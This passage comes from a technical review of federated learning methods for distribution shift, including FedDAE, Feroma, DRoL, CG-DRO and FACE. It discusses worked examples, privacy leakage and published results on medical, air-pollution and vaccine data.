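| CIFAR-10, 100 sites | 76.6% | – | 72.4% |
| Coloured digits, 2 sites | 66% | 63% | 58% |

In the clothing test, the version without data sharing achieved most of the gain. However, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues calculated the exact ratios from the class proportions they had set, so the result does not include the error from estimating them. The first two tests also involve label shift rather than covariate shift.

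In the third test, the label depends on whether the digit is low or high, but a quarter of the labels are flipped. The link between colour and label differs between the training and test data. A model without access to colour reached 68%. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe the difference between training and test data as covariate shift. In the original version of the dataset, though, the colours follow the flipped labels, so the probability of a label given the digit and its colour also changes. If their version does the same, the third test includes an outcome shift.

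The proof that weighting helps covers a simplified regression problem and fairly mild shifts. It assumes that no kind of input is more than about 2.6 times as common in the test population as in training.

They also argue that the weights make gradient inversion impossible because an attacker doesn't know them. This is wrong for the logistic model discussed earlier. The weight multiplies every number in a single patient's gradient, so it cancels when the attacker divides one number by another to recover the patient's age and creatinine value.

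### Weighting finished models: FedIWE and FedDAE

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Covariate Shift Adaptation for Missing Target Output Values*, consider one target with unlabelled inputs and use a single exchange:

1. The target sends its unlabelled inputs to every silo.
2. Each silo uses one part of its records to estimate the density ratio and a second part to train an ordinary, unweighted model.
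3. It tests the model on a third part, weighting each loss by the density ratio to estimate the loss in the target.
4. It returns the model, the estimated loss, a weight and the number of test records for each candidate setting, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters.
5. The target picks the setting with the lowest combined loss and averages the silos' predictions.

The density ratio thus affects which setting the target chooses and, in one version, how much weight each silo gets, but not how the silos train. The basic version, FedIWE, weights each silo in proportion to its number of test records. A few records with large ratios can dominate the loss estimate and make it unstable.

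The second version, FedDAE, uses the fact that the density ratio averages exactly 1 over a silo's population. If the average in a sample is 1.1, the sample has too many heavily weighted records, and FedDAE corrects the loss estimate for this. It also gives more weight to silos with more stable estimates. This could help when a silo is very unlike the target.

Xu and colleagues tested both on 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, treating each person as a small hospital and predicting a symptom score. Using weighted least squares, the mean absolute error was 0.900 without correction, 0.952 with FedIWE and 0.858 with FedDAE. A model trained on the target's own labelled data had an error of 0.883. FedIWE's plain importance weighting was worse than no correction, and FedDAE's improvement of 0.042 is smaller than its reported standard error of 0.062. With ridge regression,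 all four errors were between 0.847 and 0.869.

FedDAE did much better in simulations designed so that covariate shift held, with the lowest mean error in all 20 combinations of sample sizes. The relationship between voice and symptoms may differ between patients. That would be an outcome shift, which density ratios cannot correct.

### Feroma: profiles that follow change over time

All these methods assume that the silos' distributions stay the same during training. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping Under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents Feroma, a method that allows those distributions to change from round to round. Feroma produces a separate model for each silo and selects one for a new site.

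In each round, a silo runs its records through a neural network, reduces the resulting features to ten numbers per record and calculates their means and variances, both overall and within each label. With ten labels, the resulting profile has 220 numbers. The server compares this profile with all the profiles from the previous round and gives each earlier model a weight proportional to exp(−distance). For distances of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. If the server ignores weights below 0.1, the silo starts its next local training from a mixture of 62% of the first model and 38% of the second.

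After training with Feroma, a new site computes the part of the profile that needs no labels, and the server assigns it the model with the nearest profile, even if no silo resembles the site. FedPALS instead builds a model for the target, which may lie between the silos. By default, Feroma keeps only the models from the final round, so a model that suited an earlier population may no longer be available.

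The profiles increase the amount of data sent by less than 0.4%. They also disclose more than FedPALS's label proportions, because they describe the inputs within each label. Li and colleagues add noise for differential privacy with ε = 10, which would allow one person's record to make a given profile up to 22,000 times as likely. The actual guarantee is weaker, because they set the noise separately for each number in the profile, and the standard way to calculate the total ε is to add the values for every number that one record can affect, in every round. Before sending its profile, each silo also sends the smallest and largest value of every feature without noise, and a single unusual patient may determine such a value.

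Li and colleagues compared Feroma with FedAvg and nine other methods over 20 rounds. In the first four datasets, they created the shifts artificially and averaged the results over four kinds of shift, three levels of severity and three rates of change. They did not alter the differences within CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, or Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects.

| Accuracy | Feroma | FedAvg | Best other method |
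| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 90.7% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Clothing | 79.9% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.2% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.9% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| CheXpert | 72.4% | 59.1% | 72.3% |
| Office-Home | 42.4% | 41.0% | 42.1% |

Feroma beat the next-best method by 8 to 14 points with artificial shifts, but by at most 0.3 points on the two datasets with natural differences. It still beat FedAvg by 13 points on CheXpert. FedDrift, which came second on both natural datasets, also tracks changes over time but was too resource-intensive to run with 50 or more silos.

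Stronger privacy protection can remove much of the benefit. On handwritten digits with the most severe input shift, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ε = 10 to 57.8% with ε = 1.

Under outcome shift, unlabelled inputs don't show which model suits a new site, so Li and colleagues used 20 labelled records per class to select Feroma's models. On handwritten digits with a moderate outcome shift, the selected models were about 80% accurate, while the best available ones would have reached 89%. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so this approach requires labelling 2,000 images at the new site. In one such test, accuracy was still only 22.9%, compared with 35.6% for the best available models.

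## DRoL: combining finished models with unlabelled target data

Density ratios cannot correct an outcome shift, and a target site without outcome data cannot detect one. Wang and colleagues propose distributionally robust learning (DRoL) for this situation. Each silo fits its own regression model by any method. The target site then averages the models' predictions, with weights chosen to guard against the least favourable mixture of the silos' outcome relations. The method allows both the inputs and the outcome relations to differ between silos.

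### The set of possible targets and the reward

Let f_i(x) be the average outcome at silo i for people with inputs x. The target site knows the distribution of its own inputs, T(X), from its unlabelled records. Wang and colleagues consider every target that combines this T(X) with an outcome relation of the form

P(Y|X) = Σ_i q_i P_i(Y|X),

where P_i(Y|X) is silo i's outcome relation and the weights q_i are non-negative and sum to one. Agnostic federated learning mixes the silos' whole populations, so it also guards against age mixes that the target site could rule out from its own records. DRoL leaves only the outcome relation open.

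The reward of a model g is

R(g) = E[Y² − (Y − g(X))²],

the amount by which g reduces the squared error compared with predicting zero for everyone. If the outcome has mean zero, this is the variance that g explains. DRoL looks for the model whose reward is highest in the least favourable target of the set.

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states that this model is a weighted average of the silos' models, g(x) = Σ_i q_i f_i(x). The weights are the ones that minimise

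q′Γq = Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j Γ_ij,

where Γ_ij is the average of f_i(X) · f_j(X) over the target's inputs. The theorem requires only that the permitted models include the f_i and all their weighted averages. Finding the weights is a small quadratic problem with one unknown per silo.

The proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the mixture. If the target follows mixture q, its average outcome is f_q = Σ_i q_i f_i, and the reward simplifies to E[2f_q g − g²].

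1. If we knew q, the best model would be f_q itself, with reward E[f_q²] = q′Γq.
2. An opponent who had to move first would therefore pick the mixture with the smallest E[f_q²]. Call the model for that mixture g.
3. Moving a little way from g towards any other f_q cannot make the mean square smaller, which implies E[f_q g] ≥ E[g²]. So the reward of g is at least 2E[g²] − E[g²] = E[g²] whatever the opponent does, and moving second gives the opponent no advantage.

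We can picture each model as a point whose squared distance from the origin is its mean squared prediction on the target's inputs. The mixtures fill the shape spanned by the silos' models, and g is the point in that shape closest to the origin.

### Shared and disputed effects

Suppose two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the target data. Silo 1's model is x1 + 2·x2 and silo 2's is x1 − x2, so their coefficients on x1 are equal and their coefficients on x2 have opposite signs. The average products of the models' predictions are Γ_11 = 5, Γ_22 = 2 and Γ_12 = 1 − 2 = −1. If the weights are q = (w, 1 − w), then q′Γq = 9w² − 6w + 2, which is smallest at w = 1/3. Silo 1's model therefore gets weight 1/3 and silo 2's gets 2/3, and the combined model is x1 because the x2 terms cancel.

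| Outcome relation in the target | Highest possible reward | DRoL: x1 | Equal weights: x1 + 0.5·x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silo 1's | 5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Half of each | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Silo 2's | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |

DRoL's reward is 1 whichever silo the target resembles. Weighting the silos' models equally gives a higher reward than DRoL if silo 1 makes up more than 42% of the mixture, but does worse than predicting zero for everyone if the target resembles silo 2.

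Effects on which the silos disagree do not always cancel. If silo 1's model is 2·x1 + x2 and silo 2's is x1 − x2, silo 1's weight is 0.2 and the combined model is 1.2·x1 − 0.6·x2. Removing x2 would require equal weights, which would raise the coefficient of x1 to 1.5 and move the model further from the origin. The weights also depend on the target's inputs. If x2 has variance 4 in the target, disagreement about it matters more, so silo 1's weight rises to 7/17, or 0.41, and the coefficient of x2 shrinks to −0.18. If the variance of x2 is 0.5 or less, silo 1 gets no weight.

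This way of combining models is older than DRoL. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) introduced it for linear regression, and *Magging* (2014) showed how to compute it by fitting a model to each group separately and averaging once. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes a maximin effect as common to all groups. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020), which allows the target's inputs to differ from the silos', similarly takes a significant coefficient as a sign that the effect has the same direction everywhere. The coefficient of −0.6 above is a counterexample, since the silos' coefficients for x2 are 1 and −1. An effect with the same sign at every silo, however, cannot disappear. Wang and colleagues extend the idea from linear models to any regression method.

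They also interpret the weights as the importance of each silo for the target. But the calculation uses no outcomes from the target, so the weights cannot show which silo has the same relation between inputs and outcome as the target. In the example where x2 cancels, silo 2 gets twice silo 1's weight because its model's predictions are smaller.

### Correcting the weights for errors in the models

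The true f_i are unknown, so Γ is computed from fitted models, and their errors carry over into it. Many methods shrink predictions towards zero when data are scarce. A shrunken model is too close to the origin and gets too much weight. A small silo may therefore get more weight because its model is poor.

Suppose silo 1's fitted model is 0.8 · (x1 + 2·x2) instead of x1 + 2·x2, and silo 2's model is exact. The estimate of Γ_11 is then 3.2 instead of 5, and silo 1's weight is 0.41 instead of 0.33.

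Wang and colleagues estimate this error from records that the silo did not use for fitting. For each pair of silos, they use the fitted models to average f_i(x) · (f_j(x) − y) over silo j's held-out records, weighting each record by the density ratio. They subtract this average from Γ_ij, then repeat the calculation and subtraction with i and j exchanged. In the example, the average for Γ_11 is −0.8. Subtracting it twice gives 4.8, and silo 1's weight becomes 0.34. To use every record for both fitting and error estimation, each silo splits its data in half, fits a model on each half and estimates that model's error on the other.

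The density ratios are estimates, but Wang and colleagues prove that even inconsistent estimates leave the error bound at the same order as without the correction. They tested the correction on three simulated silos with 100 to 1,000 records each. It improved both the weights and the combined model, with larger gains for larger silos. Density ratios estimated by logistic regression worked about as well as the true ones.

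As with density ratios, no choice of weights can make up for patients missing from the training data. If a hospital has almost no patients over 90, its model's predictions for a nursing home are little better than guesses.

### What the silos and the target exchange

Without the bias correction, each silo sends its finished model to the target site once. The target site runs all the models on its own records, so its inputs never leave the site. It then computes Γ and the weights, and uses the weights to average the predictions.

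Averaging predictions is more flexible than averaging parameters, which is what FedAvg does. One silo can use a random forest and another a neural network. The models need no common starting point, and drift cannot occur because there is no joint training. But each model learns only from its own silo's records, so a small hospital's model doesn't benefit from the other silos' data. The target site also has to store and run every model with a positive weight.

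The bias correction requires more communication. Estimating density ratios requires the target site to send the silos information about its inputs, and in the published procedure it sends the unlabelled records themselves. Each silo must also receive the other silos' models, run them on its own held-out records, and return one average for each model. A hospital that is not allowed to release patient records could use the uncorrected version and accept less accurate weights.

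Wang and colleagues consider the method compliant with privacy rules such as HIPAA because the silos share models instead of raw data. But HIPAA has no provision on model parameters, and a finished model can leak training data. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain the training records themselves. Secure aggregation cannot hide the individual models, because the target site needs each one separately to compute Γ.

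### Unequal noise and the choice of benchmark

Worst-case training on squared error favours noisy silos, as in the earlier two-silo example. With two silos whose noise variances are σ_1² and σ_2², the worst-case solution gives silo 1 the weight

q_1 = 1/2 + (σ_1² − σ_2²) / (2E[(f_1 − f_2)²]),

cut off at 0 and 1. (Wang and colleagues' published formula omits the 2 in the denominator, but the 2 follows from the last equation before that formula in their proof.) For the models x1 + 2·x2 and x1 − x2, the expectation is 9. If silo 1's noise variance exceeds silo 2's by 9 or more, the solution is simply silo 1's model. The reward avoids this problem because noise raises Y² and (Y − g(X))² by the same amount and cancels.

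Minimising the largest excess loss (also called regret), as described earlier, gives the centre of the smallest circle around the silos' models. For two silos, this is the plain average of their models. Wang and colleagues prefer the reward because finding that centre can become computationally intractable when prior knowledge restricts the possible mixtures.

The reward has its own drawback, since the result depends on the benchmark of predicting zero. In the earlier hospital example with outcome shift, the risk for the target's old patients could be anything from A's 20% to B's 30%. DRoL picks the value closest to zero, so A gets all the weight and the predicted complication rate in the target is 12.5%. For a hospital planning beds, this is the least cautious answer in the range.

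Wang and colleagues allow any fixed function h(x) as the benchmark and replace f_i with f_i − h in Γ. If h is a constant 25%, DRoL predicts 25% for old patients and 15% overall. If h is a constant 30%, it gives all the weight to B and predicts 17.5%. Choosing the benchmark is therefore a modelling decision. Subtracting the average outcome first would make zero a natural benchmark, but the target's average outcome is unknown.

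### Narrowing the set with prior knowledge

If experts have some idea of the target's mixture, DRoL can search only some of the possible weights, such as those within a distance ρ of a prior guess. In the example where x2 cancels, suppose they believe that silo 1 makes up at least half of the mixture. The best permitted model is then x1 + 0.5·x2, and the guaranteed reward rises from 1 to 1.25. If this belief is wrong and the target resembles silo 2, the reward is −0.25.

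Wang and colleagues tested this with four simulated silos and a target mixture that gave one silo a weight of 0.6 and split the rest equally among the other three. They estimated the prior guess by finding the mixture of silo models that best fitted 20, 50 or 100 labelled target records. Even with 20 labels, DRoL did better with this guess than without prior knowledge. Restricting the weights tightly around equal values, which were wrong here, made DRoL worse. A model trained only on the labelled target records did much worse than DRoL when it had 20 or 50 labels. With 100, it did better than DRoL without prior knowledge, but DRoL guided by the same 100 labels did better than both.

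### Simulations and air pollution in Beijing

In their main simulation, Wang and colleagues used 3 to 10 silos and five inputs, with a nonlinear relation between the inputs and the outcome that differed between silos. The target had 20,000 unlabelled records. In one version every silo had 1,000 records, and in the other the first silo held about half or more of the data. They compared DRoL with training on the pooled records, training on the pooled records weighted by density ratio, and worst-case training without target data.

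DRoL had the highest worst-case reward for every number of silos in both versions. This is partly expected, because the score is the quantity that DRoL maximises. It is more informative that density-ratio weighting did little better than plain pooling, although it used the target's inputs. Both pooled methods also changed markedly when one silo dominated the data, whereas DRoL and worst-case training without target data remained stable.

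The real-data study used measurements of PM2.5 (fine-particle air pollution) from 12 monitoring sites in Beijing between 2013 and 2016. Five sites served as silos and the other seven as targets. The models predicted pollution from temperature, pressure, dew point, precipitation and wind. For each of the 16 seasons, Wang and colleagues scored each method by its reward at the target site where it did worst. DRoL came first in every season except the winter of 2015, when it was slightly behind worst-case training without target data.

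This is better evidence than the simulation, because nothing guaranteed that the seven sites were mixtures of the five. But all the sites are in one city, and a score based on the worst site doesn't show how much accuracy DRoL's conservative approach lost at the other six. Wang and colleagues also examined one target site in summer, where they had about 100 labelled records. A model trained only on those records did worst of the methods compared there, but using the records to narrow DRoL's set improved DRoL's predictions.

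### CG-DRO: the extension to classification

DRoL's theorem relies on squared error. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, extend the approach to classification and call the result CG-DRO. The set of targets is the same, but the loss is cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss from the earlier coin-toss example. For a yes/no outcome and a logistic model with parameters θ, the problem is

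min_θ max_q [ S(θ) − Σ_i q_i θ·m_i ].

Here S(θ) is the average of log(1 + exp(θ·x)) over the target's inputs. The vector m_i is the average of f_i(x) · x over the same inputs, where f_i(x) is now the probability of a "yes" under silo i's outcome relation.

The combined model no longer has a formula, and it is not an average of the silos' models. Guo and colleagues solve the game with the Mirror Prox algorithm, which takes a trial step for θ and q, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to take the real step from the starting point. This reduces the tendency of such games to oscillate. The vectors m_i do not depend on θ, so the silos need to contribute to them only once, and the server can run the rest alone. With 20 inputs, each m_i has 20 numbers. Estimating these vectors requires a classifier from each silo and a density-ratio correction like DRoL's.

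With cross-entropy, the least favourable mixture is again the one with the most unpredictable outcomes. In the hospital example, with age as an input, this is the mixture whose risks are closest to 50%. CG-DRO would therefore give B all the weight and predict a complication rate of 17.5%, whereas DRoL with its default benchmark predicts 12.5%. Both methods use the same data and the same set of targets, so their predictions differ only because they score predictions differently.

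Guo and colleagues found that the weights can be very unstable. They ran 500 simulations of two silos, each with 400 records and 20 inputs. When the relation between inputs and outcome was similar in both silos, silo 1's weight varied widely between 0 and 1 across runs. When the relations differed strongly in only a few coefficients, its weight was usually close to 0. In both cases, the estimated coefficients did not follow a normal distribution, so the usual confidence intervals were unreliable.

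Their alternative works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the estimated m_i, about as large as their sampling error, and repeat this 500 times or more.
2. Discard the most extreme draws and compute the weights for each of the others.
3. Compute an ordinary confidence interval for each set of weights and take the union of all the intervals.

At least one draw should come very close to the correct weights, and its interval covers the true coefficient with the intended probability. In simulations, the combined intervals kept their 95% coverage where ordinary and bootstrap intervals fell short. The 500 draws took about 20 seconds. CG-DRO also had a lower worst-case loss than both pooled training and worst-case training without target data, but Guo and colleagues tested it only on simulated data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026)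 proposes another classification method inspired by maximin effects. It is designed for targets with few unlabelled records and for silos where labels are strongly associated with irrelevant features, such as the background of a photograph.

### How plausible is the mixture assumption?

Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*, point out that most adaptation methods rely on the assumption that the target matches at least one source population. Letting the target be a mixture of source populations is a weaker assumption, and it seems reasonable for a new hospital that draws patients from the areas of several existing ones.

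However, DRoL applies the same weights q_i to every kind of patient, whereas in a population drawn from several silos, each silo's share generally varies with the kind of patient. In the pool of hospitals A and B, A supplies 96% of the young patients but only 72% of the old ones. If the hospitals' risks differed for both age groups, no single set of weights would reproduce the pool's outcome relation. DRoL's set contains such a population only if the silos have the same distribution of inputs or if their outcome relations happen to agree for the inputs where the mix of silos differs from the weights.

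The guarantee can still hold under some violations of its assumptions. Suppose the silos' models are x1 + 2·x2 and x1 − x2, so that DRoL uses x1, and the target's true relation is a·x1 + b·x2. The reward is then 2a − 1 whatever the value of b. An effect of x2 far outside the silos' range therefore does not lower the reward, but if a is below 0.5, DRoL does worse than predicting zero.

Wang and colleagues simulated a similar case with 200 inputs and five silos. Ten inputs had the same coefficient of 0.5 everywhere, and three had random coefficients that differed between silos. The target's coefficients for those three were new random draws, so the target was generally not a mixture of the silos. DRoL still had a higher reward than pooled training. As the silos grew, DRoL's coefficients approached the shared ones, while the squared distance between pooled training's coefficients and the shared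 ones levelled off at about 0.4. However, the draw was favourable to DRoL because the silos' random coefficients could cancel exactly, which is possible only about 31% of the time with five silos and three such inputs.

Unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the mixture assumption holds, so it is worth collecting a few labelled target records. If even the best-fitting mixture of the silos' models leaves errors that depend systematically on the inputs, the target's outcome relation probably lies outside the set of such mixtures. If the assumption does hold, the same records can make DRoL less cautious, as in the test with 20 labels.

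## FACE: estimating a treatment effect for a target population from many sites

Sometimes a target site has complete records, including outcomes, but too few of them for a precise answer. Other sites' data could help, but they could also cause negative transfer, where adding a silo makes the result for the target worse. For this situation, Han, Hou and colleagues (2023) propose a method that estimates how much better one treatment works than another in the target population, in *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects*. They used FACE to compare two COVID-19 vaccines across five regional sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans.

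### Treatment effects and double robustness

The average treatment effect is the difference between the average outcome if everyone in the target population received the treatment and the average outcome if nobody did. Each patient experiences only one of the two outcomes, and doctors rarely choose treatments at random, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can be misleading.

Suppose half of the target's patients are young. A drug lowers the risk of a complication from 5% to 3% in the young and from 20% to 12% in the old, so its average effect is −5 percentage points. Doctors give it to 20% of the young and 80% of the old. The complication rate is then 10.2% among patients who take the drug and 8% among those who don't. The drug looks harmful because most of the people who take it are old.

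Two kinds of model can correct this. The propensity score is the probability that a patient with given covariates (recorded characteristics such as age) receives the treatment. Weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they actually received makes the two groups comparable. An outcome model instead predicts what would happen to each patient with and without the drug. A doubly robust estimate uses both:

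Δ = average of [m(1,x) − m(0,x)] + average of ±[y − m(a,x)]/π(a,x).

Here m(a,x) is the predicted outcome under treatment a, and π(a,x) is the probability of receiving that treatment. The sign is plus for treated patients and minus for untreated ones. The second average corrects for the outcome model's errors.

The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the propensity scores are right. Suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts 10.2% for everyone with the drug and 8% for everyone without it. The first average is then +2.2 points. With the right propensity scores, the correction is −7.2 points, and the sum is the true effect of −5 points. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero in each age group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights.

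### The three steps of FACE

The target can be one site or several. With one target site, FACE works as follows:

1. The target site fits both models to its own records. It sends the other sites (the sources) its covariate means and the parameters of its outcome model. An analysis centre receives the target's own estimate Δ_T, its correction δ_T and their estimated errors.
2. Each source k fits its own propensity model and reweights its records to match the target's covariate means. It then computes the correction on its own patients, using the target's outcome model. It sends the centre this correction, δ_k, with its variance and its sensitivity to the numbers that the target sent.
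3. The centre chooses a weight η_k for each source and computes Δ_T + Σ_k η_k(δ_k − δ_T).

The reweighting in step 2 uses an exponential tilt, a density ratio of the form

r(x) = exp(γ_0 + γ·x).

The source chooses γ_0 and γ so that the weights average one and its weighted covariate means equal the target's. Hospital A from the earlier example is 80% young and the target is 50% young. If x is 1 for old patients and 0 for young, the solution is γ_0 = −0.47 and γ = 1.39. These values give the same weights as before, 0.625 for the young and 2.5 for the old. The target had to disclose only one number, its mean of x.

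Two populations can have equal means and still differ. Suppose half of the patients at each site are old and half have diabetes. The tilt then gives every record a weight of one, even if all the diabetics at the target are old while age and diabetes are unrelated at the source. The target could fix this by also sending the share of patients who are both old and diabetic, but each added statistic discloses more about its patients.

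If hospital A has the same risks as the target and gives the drug to half of each age group, its correction is also −7.2 points, so adding its records makes the estimate more precise without changing it. At a source where the drug does nothing for old patients, the correction would be −3.2 points, which implies an effect of −1 instead of −5. All sites use the target's outcome model, so the centre can compare their corrections directly. But the centre needs to see each site's correction separately, so secure aggregation cannot hide them.

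### How the penalty excludes biased sites

The centre chooses the weights that minimise

N · Var(η) + λ Σ_k |η_k| (δ_k − δ_T)²,

where N is the total number of records and Var(η) is the estimated variance of the combined estimate. The second term is a penalty for using sites that disagree with the target.

Suppose there is one source, and the correction has a standard error of 1 point at the target and 0.5 at the source. We ignore the error in the average prediction, which both share, and set λ/N to 0.5.

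| Difference between corrections, in points | Source's weight | Bias if the difference is real | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the sites agree, the weights are inversely proportional to the variances, as in an ordinary meta-analysis. At a difference of 2 points, the penalty on even a tiny weight exceeds the gain in precision, so the source gets zero weight. A penalty on the squared weight would shrink the source's weight but not to zero.

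Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, FACE gives biased sites a weight of zero with high probability, and its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the target's data alone. The weighting also protects against badly fitted models at a source site, since they too can push that site's correction away from the target's.

The middle rows of the table show how FACE can fail. If the real difference is 1 point and the source's weight is 0.60, a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect only about 78% of the time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably detect biases about as large as the sampling error, and that such biases can make the intervals too narrow. They suggest a modified penalty, or wider intervals that allow for errors in selecting sites.

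FACE can also select the wrong sites. If the target's own estimate is biased, the penalty favours sources with the same bias and rejects the correct ones. Han and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, but their published validation score contains only the variance, so it tends to favour a weak penalty. Anyone implementing FACE should therefore check that clearly biased sites are excluded.

### Simulated sites and the vaccine comparison

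In one simulation, Han and colleagues varied the number of sites, each with 200 records. The true effect was 3.8 at five source sites and 3.0 at the target and all other sources. In the table, error is the root mean squared error, and coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true effect.

| | 10 sites | 20 sites | 40 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error, target only | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
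| Error, FACE | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Error, sites weighted by size | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Interval length, target only | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| Interval length, FACE | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Coverage, FACE | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| Coverage, sites weighted by size | 71% | 81% | 86% |

With 40 sites, FACE's intervals were 41% shorter than those from the target data alone, but its error was only 3% smaller. Weighting sites by size gave less than half of FACE's error because only five of the 39 sources were biased. With ten sites, five of the nine sources were biased, and weighting by size did worse than using the target data alone.

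The vaccine study covered 608,359 veterans who had received two doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine by March 2021. Han and colleagues treated each of the five regions in turn as the target. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, residence and major illnesses, and looked at infections and deaths with COVID-19 within 120 and 180 days of the second dose. With FACE, the estimated rate of infection within 180 days was about one percentage point lower for Moderna than for Pfizer in every region. The raw gap ranged from 0.17 points in the Midwest to 1.37 in the Pacific region. Some of the agreement between regions may come from the method, because each region's estimate can use information from the other four.

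Compared with using only the target region's records, FACE reduced the standard errors by 26% to 67%, depending on the region and the outcome. This changed some conclusions, including the one about infections within 180 days in the Continental region. But a 67% reduction would normally require about nine times as many patients, and all five regions together have only 4.3 to 6.5 times as many as any one of them. The extra precision may have come from a more even mix of the two vaccines among similar patients in the other regions. The standard errors could also be too small, as they were in the simulation with 40 sites.

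### Survival data: comparison with pooling and meta-analysis

In many medical studies the outcome is the time until an event, such as infection, and some participants leave before the event happens, which is called censoring. Liu, Levis and colleagues extend FACE to such data in *Privacy-Protected Causal Survival Analysis Under Distribution Shift* (2026). For each treatment, they estimate the share of the target population that would still be free of the event on each day. Every site also models how long participants stay under observation, and the centre chooses separate weights for each treatment and day.

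They simulated five sites with 300 patients each, one of them the target, and repeated the simulation 500 times for each of five situations. They compared their federated estimate with four others:

- an estimate from the target's records alone;
- pooling all the raw records without adjustment;
- an inverse-variance meta-analysis, in which each site computes its own estimate and gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance;
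- the same meta-analysis with an added density-ratio correction for the target's covariates.

The table gives results for treated patients on day 30. The first number is the mean squared error divided by that of the target-only estimate, and the second is the coverage of the 95% intervals.

| | Federated | Target only | Meta-analysis, reweighted | Meta-analysis | Pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
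| No shift | 0.91, 90% | 1, 92% | 0.40, 80% | 0.25, 86% | 0.18, 94% |
| Covariate shift | 0.91, 97% | 1, 94% | 0.48, 91% | 1.27, 55% | 2.21, 37% |
| Outcome shift | 0.84, 91% | 1, 92% | 13.8, 1% | 18.2, 0.4% | 25.3, 0% |
| Censoring shift | 0.87, 90% | 1, 92% | 0.65, 71% | 0.22, 87% | 0.16, 93% |
| All three shifts | 0.90, 97% | 1, 94% | 0.84, 89% | 32.4, 0% | 47.4, 0% |

(Liu and colleagues define the first number as a ratio of root mean squared errors. On that scale, pooling five equal sites without any shift should give about 0.45, and on the squared scale about 0.2, so the published values must be squared errors.)

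The federated estimate had negligible bias in all five situations. The reweighted meta-analysis was slightly biased under covariate or censoring shift but strongly biased under outcome shift. Pooling and the plain meta-analysis were also strongly biased under covariate shift.

Under outcome shift, pooling all sites' data gave a typical error five times as large as using the target's records alone, and none of the 500 intervals from pooling contained the true value. Access to every site's raw data therefore doesn't solve the problem if the analysis ignores the shift. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether any method, even with pooled data, can improve on the target-only estimate when the outcome relation differs between sites.

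The federated method is conservative, which limits its gains when the sites are alike. Without any shift, it reduced the typical error by about 5%, whereas pooling reduced it by 58%. Larger sources did not help: with 1,000 patients at each source, the federated ratio was 0.94. The gains were larger when few of the target's treated patients resembled its untreated ones. The ratios then ranged from 0.41 to 0.54, so the typical error was 27% to 36% smaller than with the target's data alone.

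This extension also seems to disclose more than FACE does. The sites send the centre influence functions, which measure each patient's contribution to the estimate, although Liu and colleagues describe everything the sites send as summary-level. They report that the amount of data grows with the number of patients times the number of days. A patient's contribution jumps on the day of the event, so the centre could work out when the event happened. The sites could avoid this by sending sums of squares and products instead, which are enough to choose the weights.

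### HIV antibody trials with South Africa as the target

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two coordinated trials that tested whether infusions of an antibody prevent HIV infection. The trials had 4,611 participants and used HIV diagnosis by week 80 as the main outcome.

| | Participants | Diagnoses on placebo | Diagnoses on antibody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 1,019 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
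| Other sub-Saharan countries | 905 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Brazil and Peru | 1,274 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| United States and Switzerland | 1,413 | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The African participants were women, and the others were cisgender men or transgender people. When South Africa was the target, its own data got the largest weight on average, followed by data from the other African countries, which had similar participants and infection rates. The resulting survival curves resembled those from South Africa's data alone, while pooling and the plain meta-analysis gave visibly different curves.

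South Africa had only 43 diagnoses, so borrowing helped most early in the trial, when there were few events. On some early days, its own data could not produce a valid confidence interval, but the federated method could. In one arm of the trial, the federated standard error was about half the target-only figure on day 148 but 97% of it by day 512. In the other arm, it was almost unchanged throughout. When the target was Brazil and Peru, or the United States and Switzerland, nearly all the weight stayed on the target's own data. This is a favourable test because the trials assigned treatment at random, so the propensity scores are known and the target's own estimate is a reliable anchor.

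### Poor overlap and covariates missing at the target

Exponential tilting gives less precise estimates when a source has few patients like the target's. If 1% of a source's 10,000 patients are old and the target is half old, each old patient gets a weight of 50 and each young one about 0.5, which reduces the effective sample size to about 400. Liu and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis when overlap is limited. They also warn that the survival curve may be impossible to identify if some kinds of patient never receive one of the treatments.

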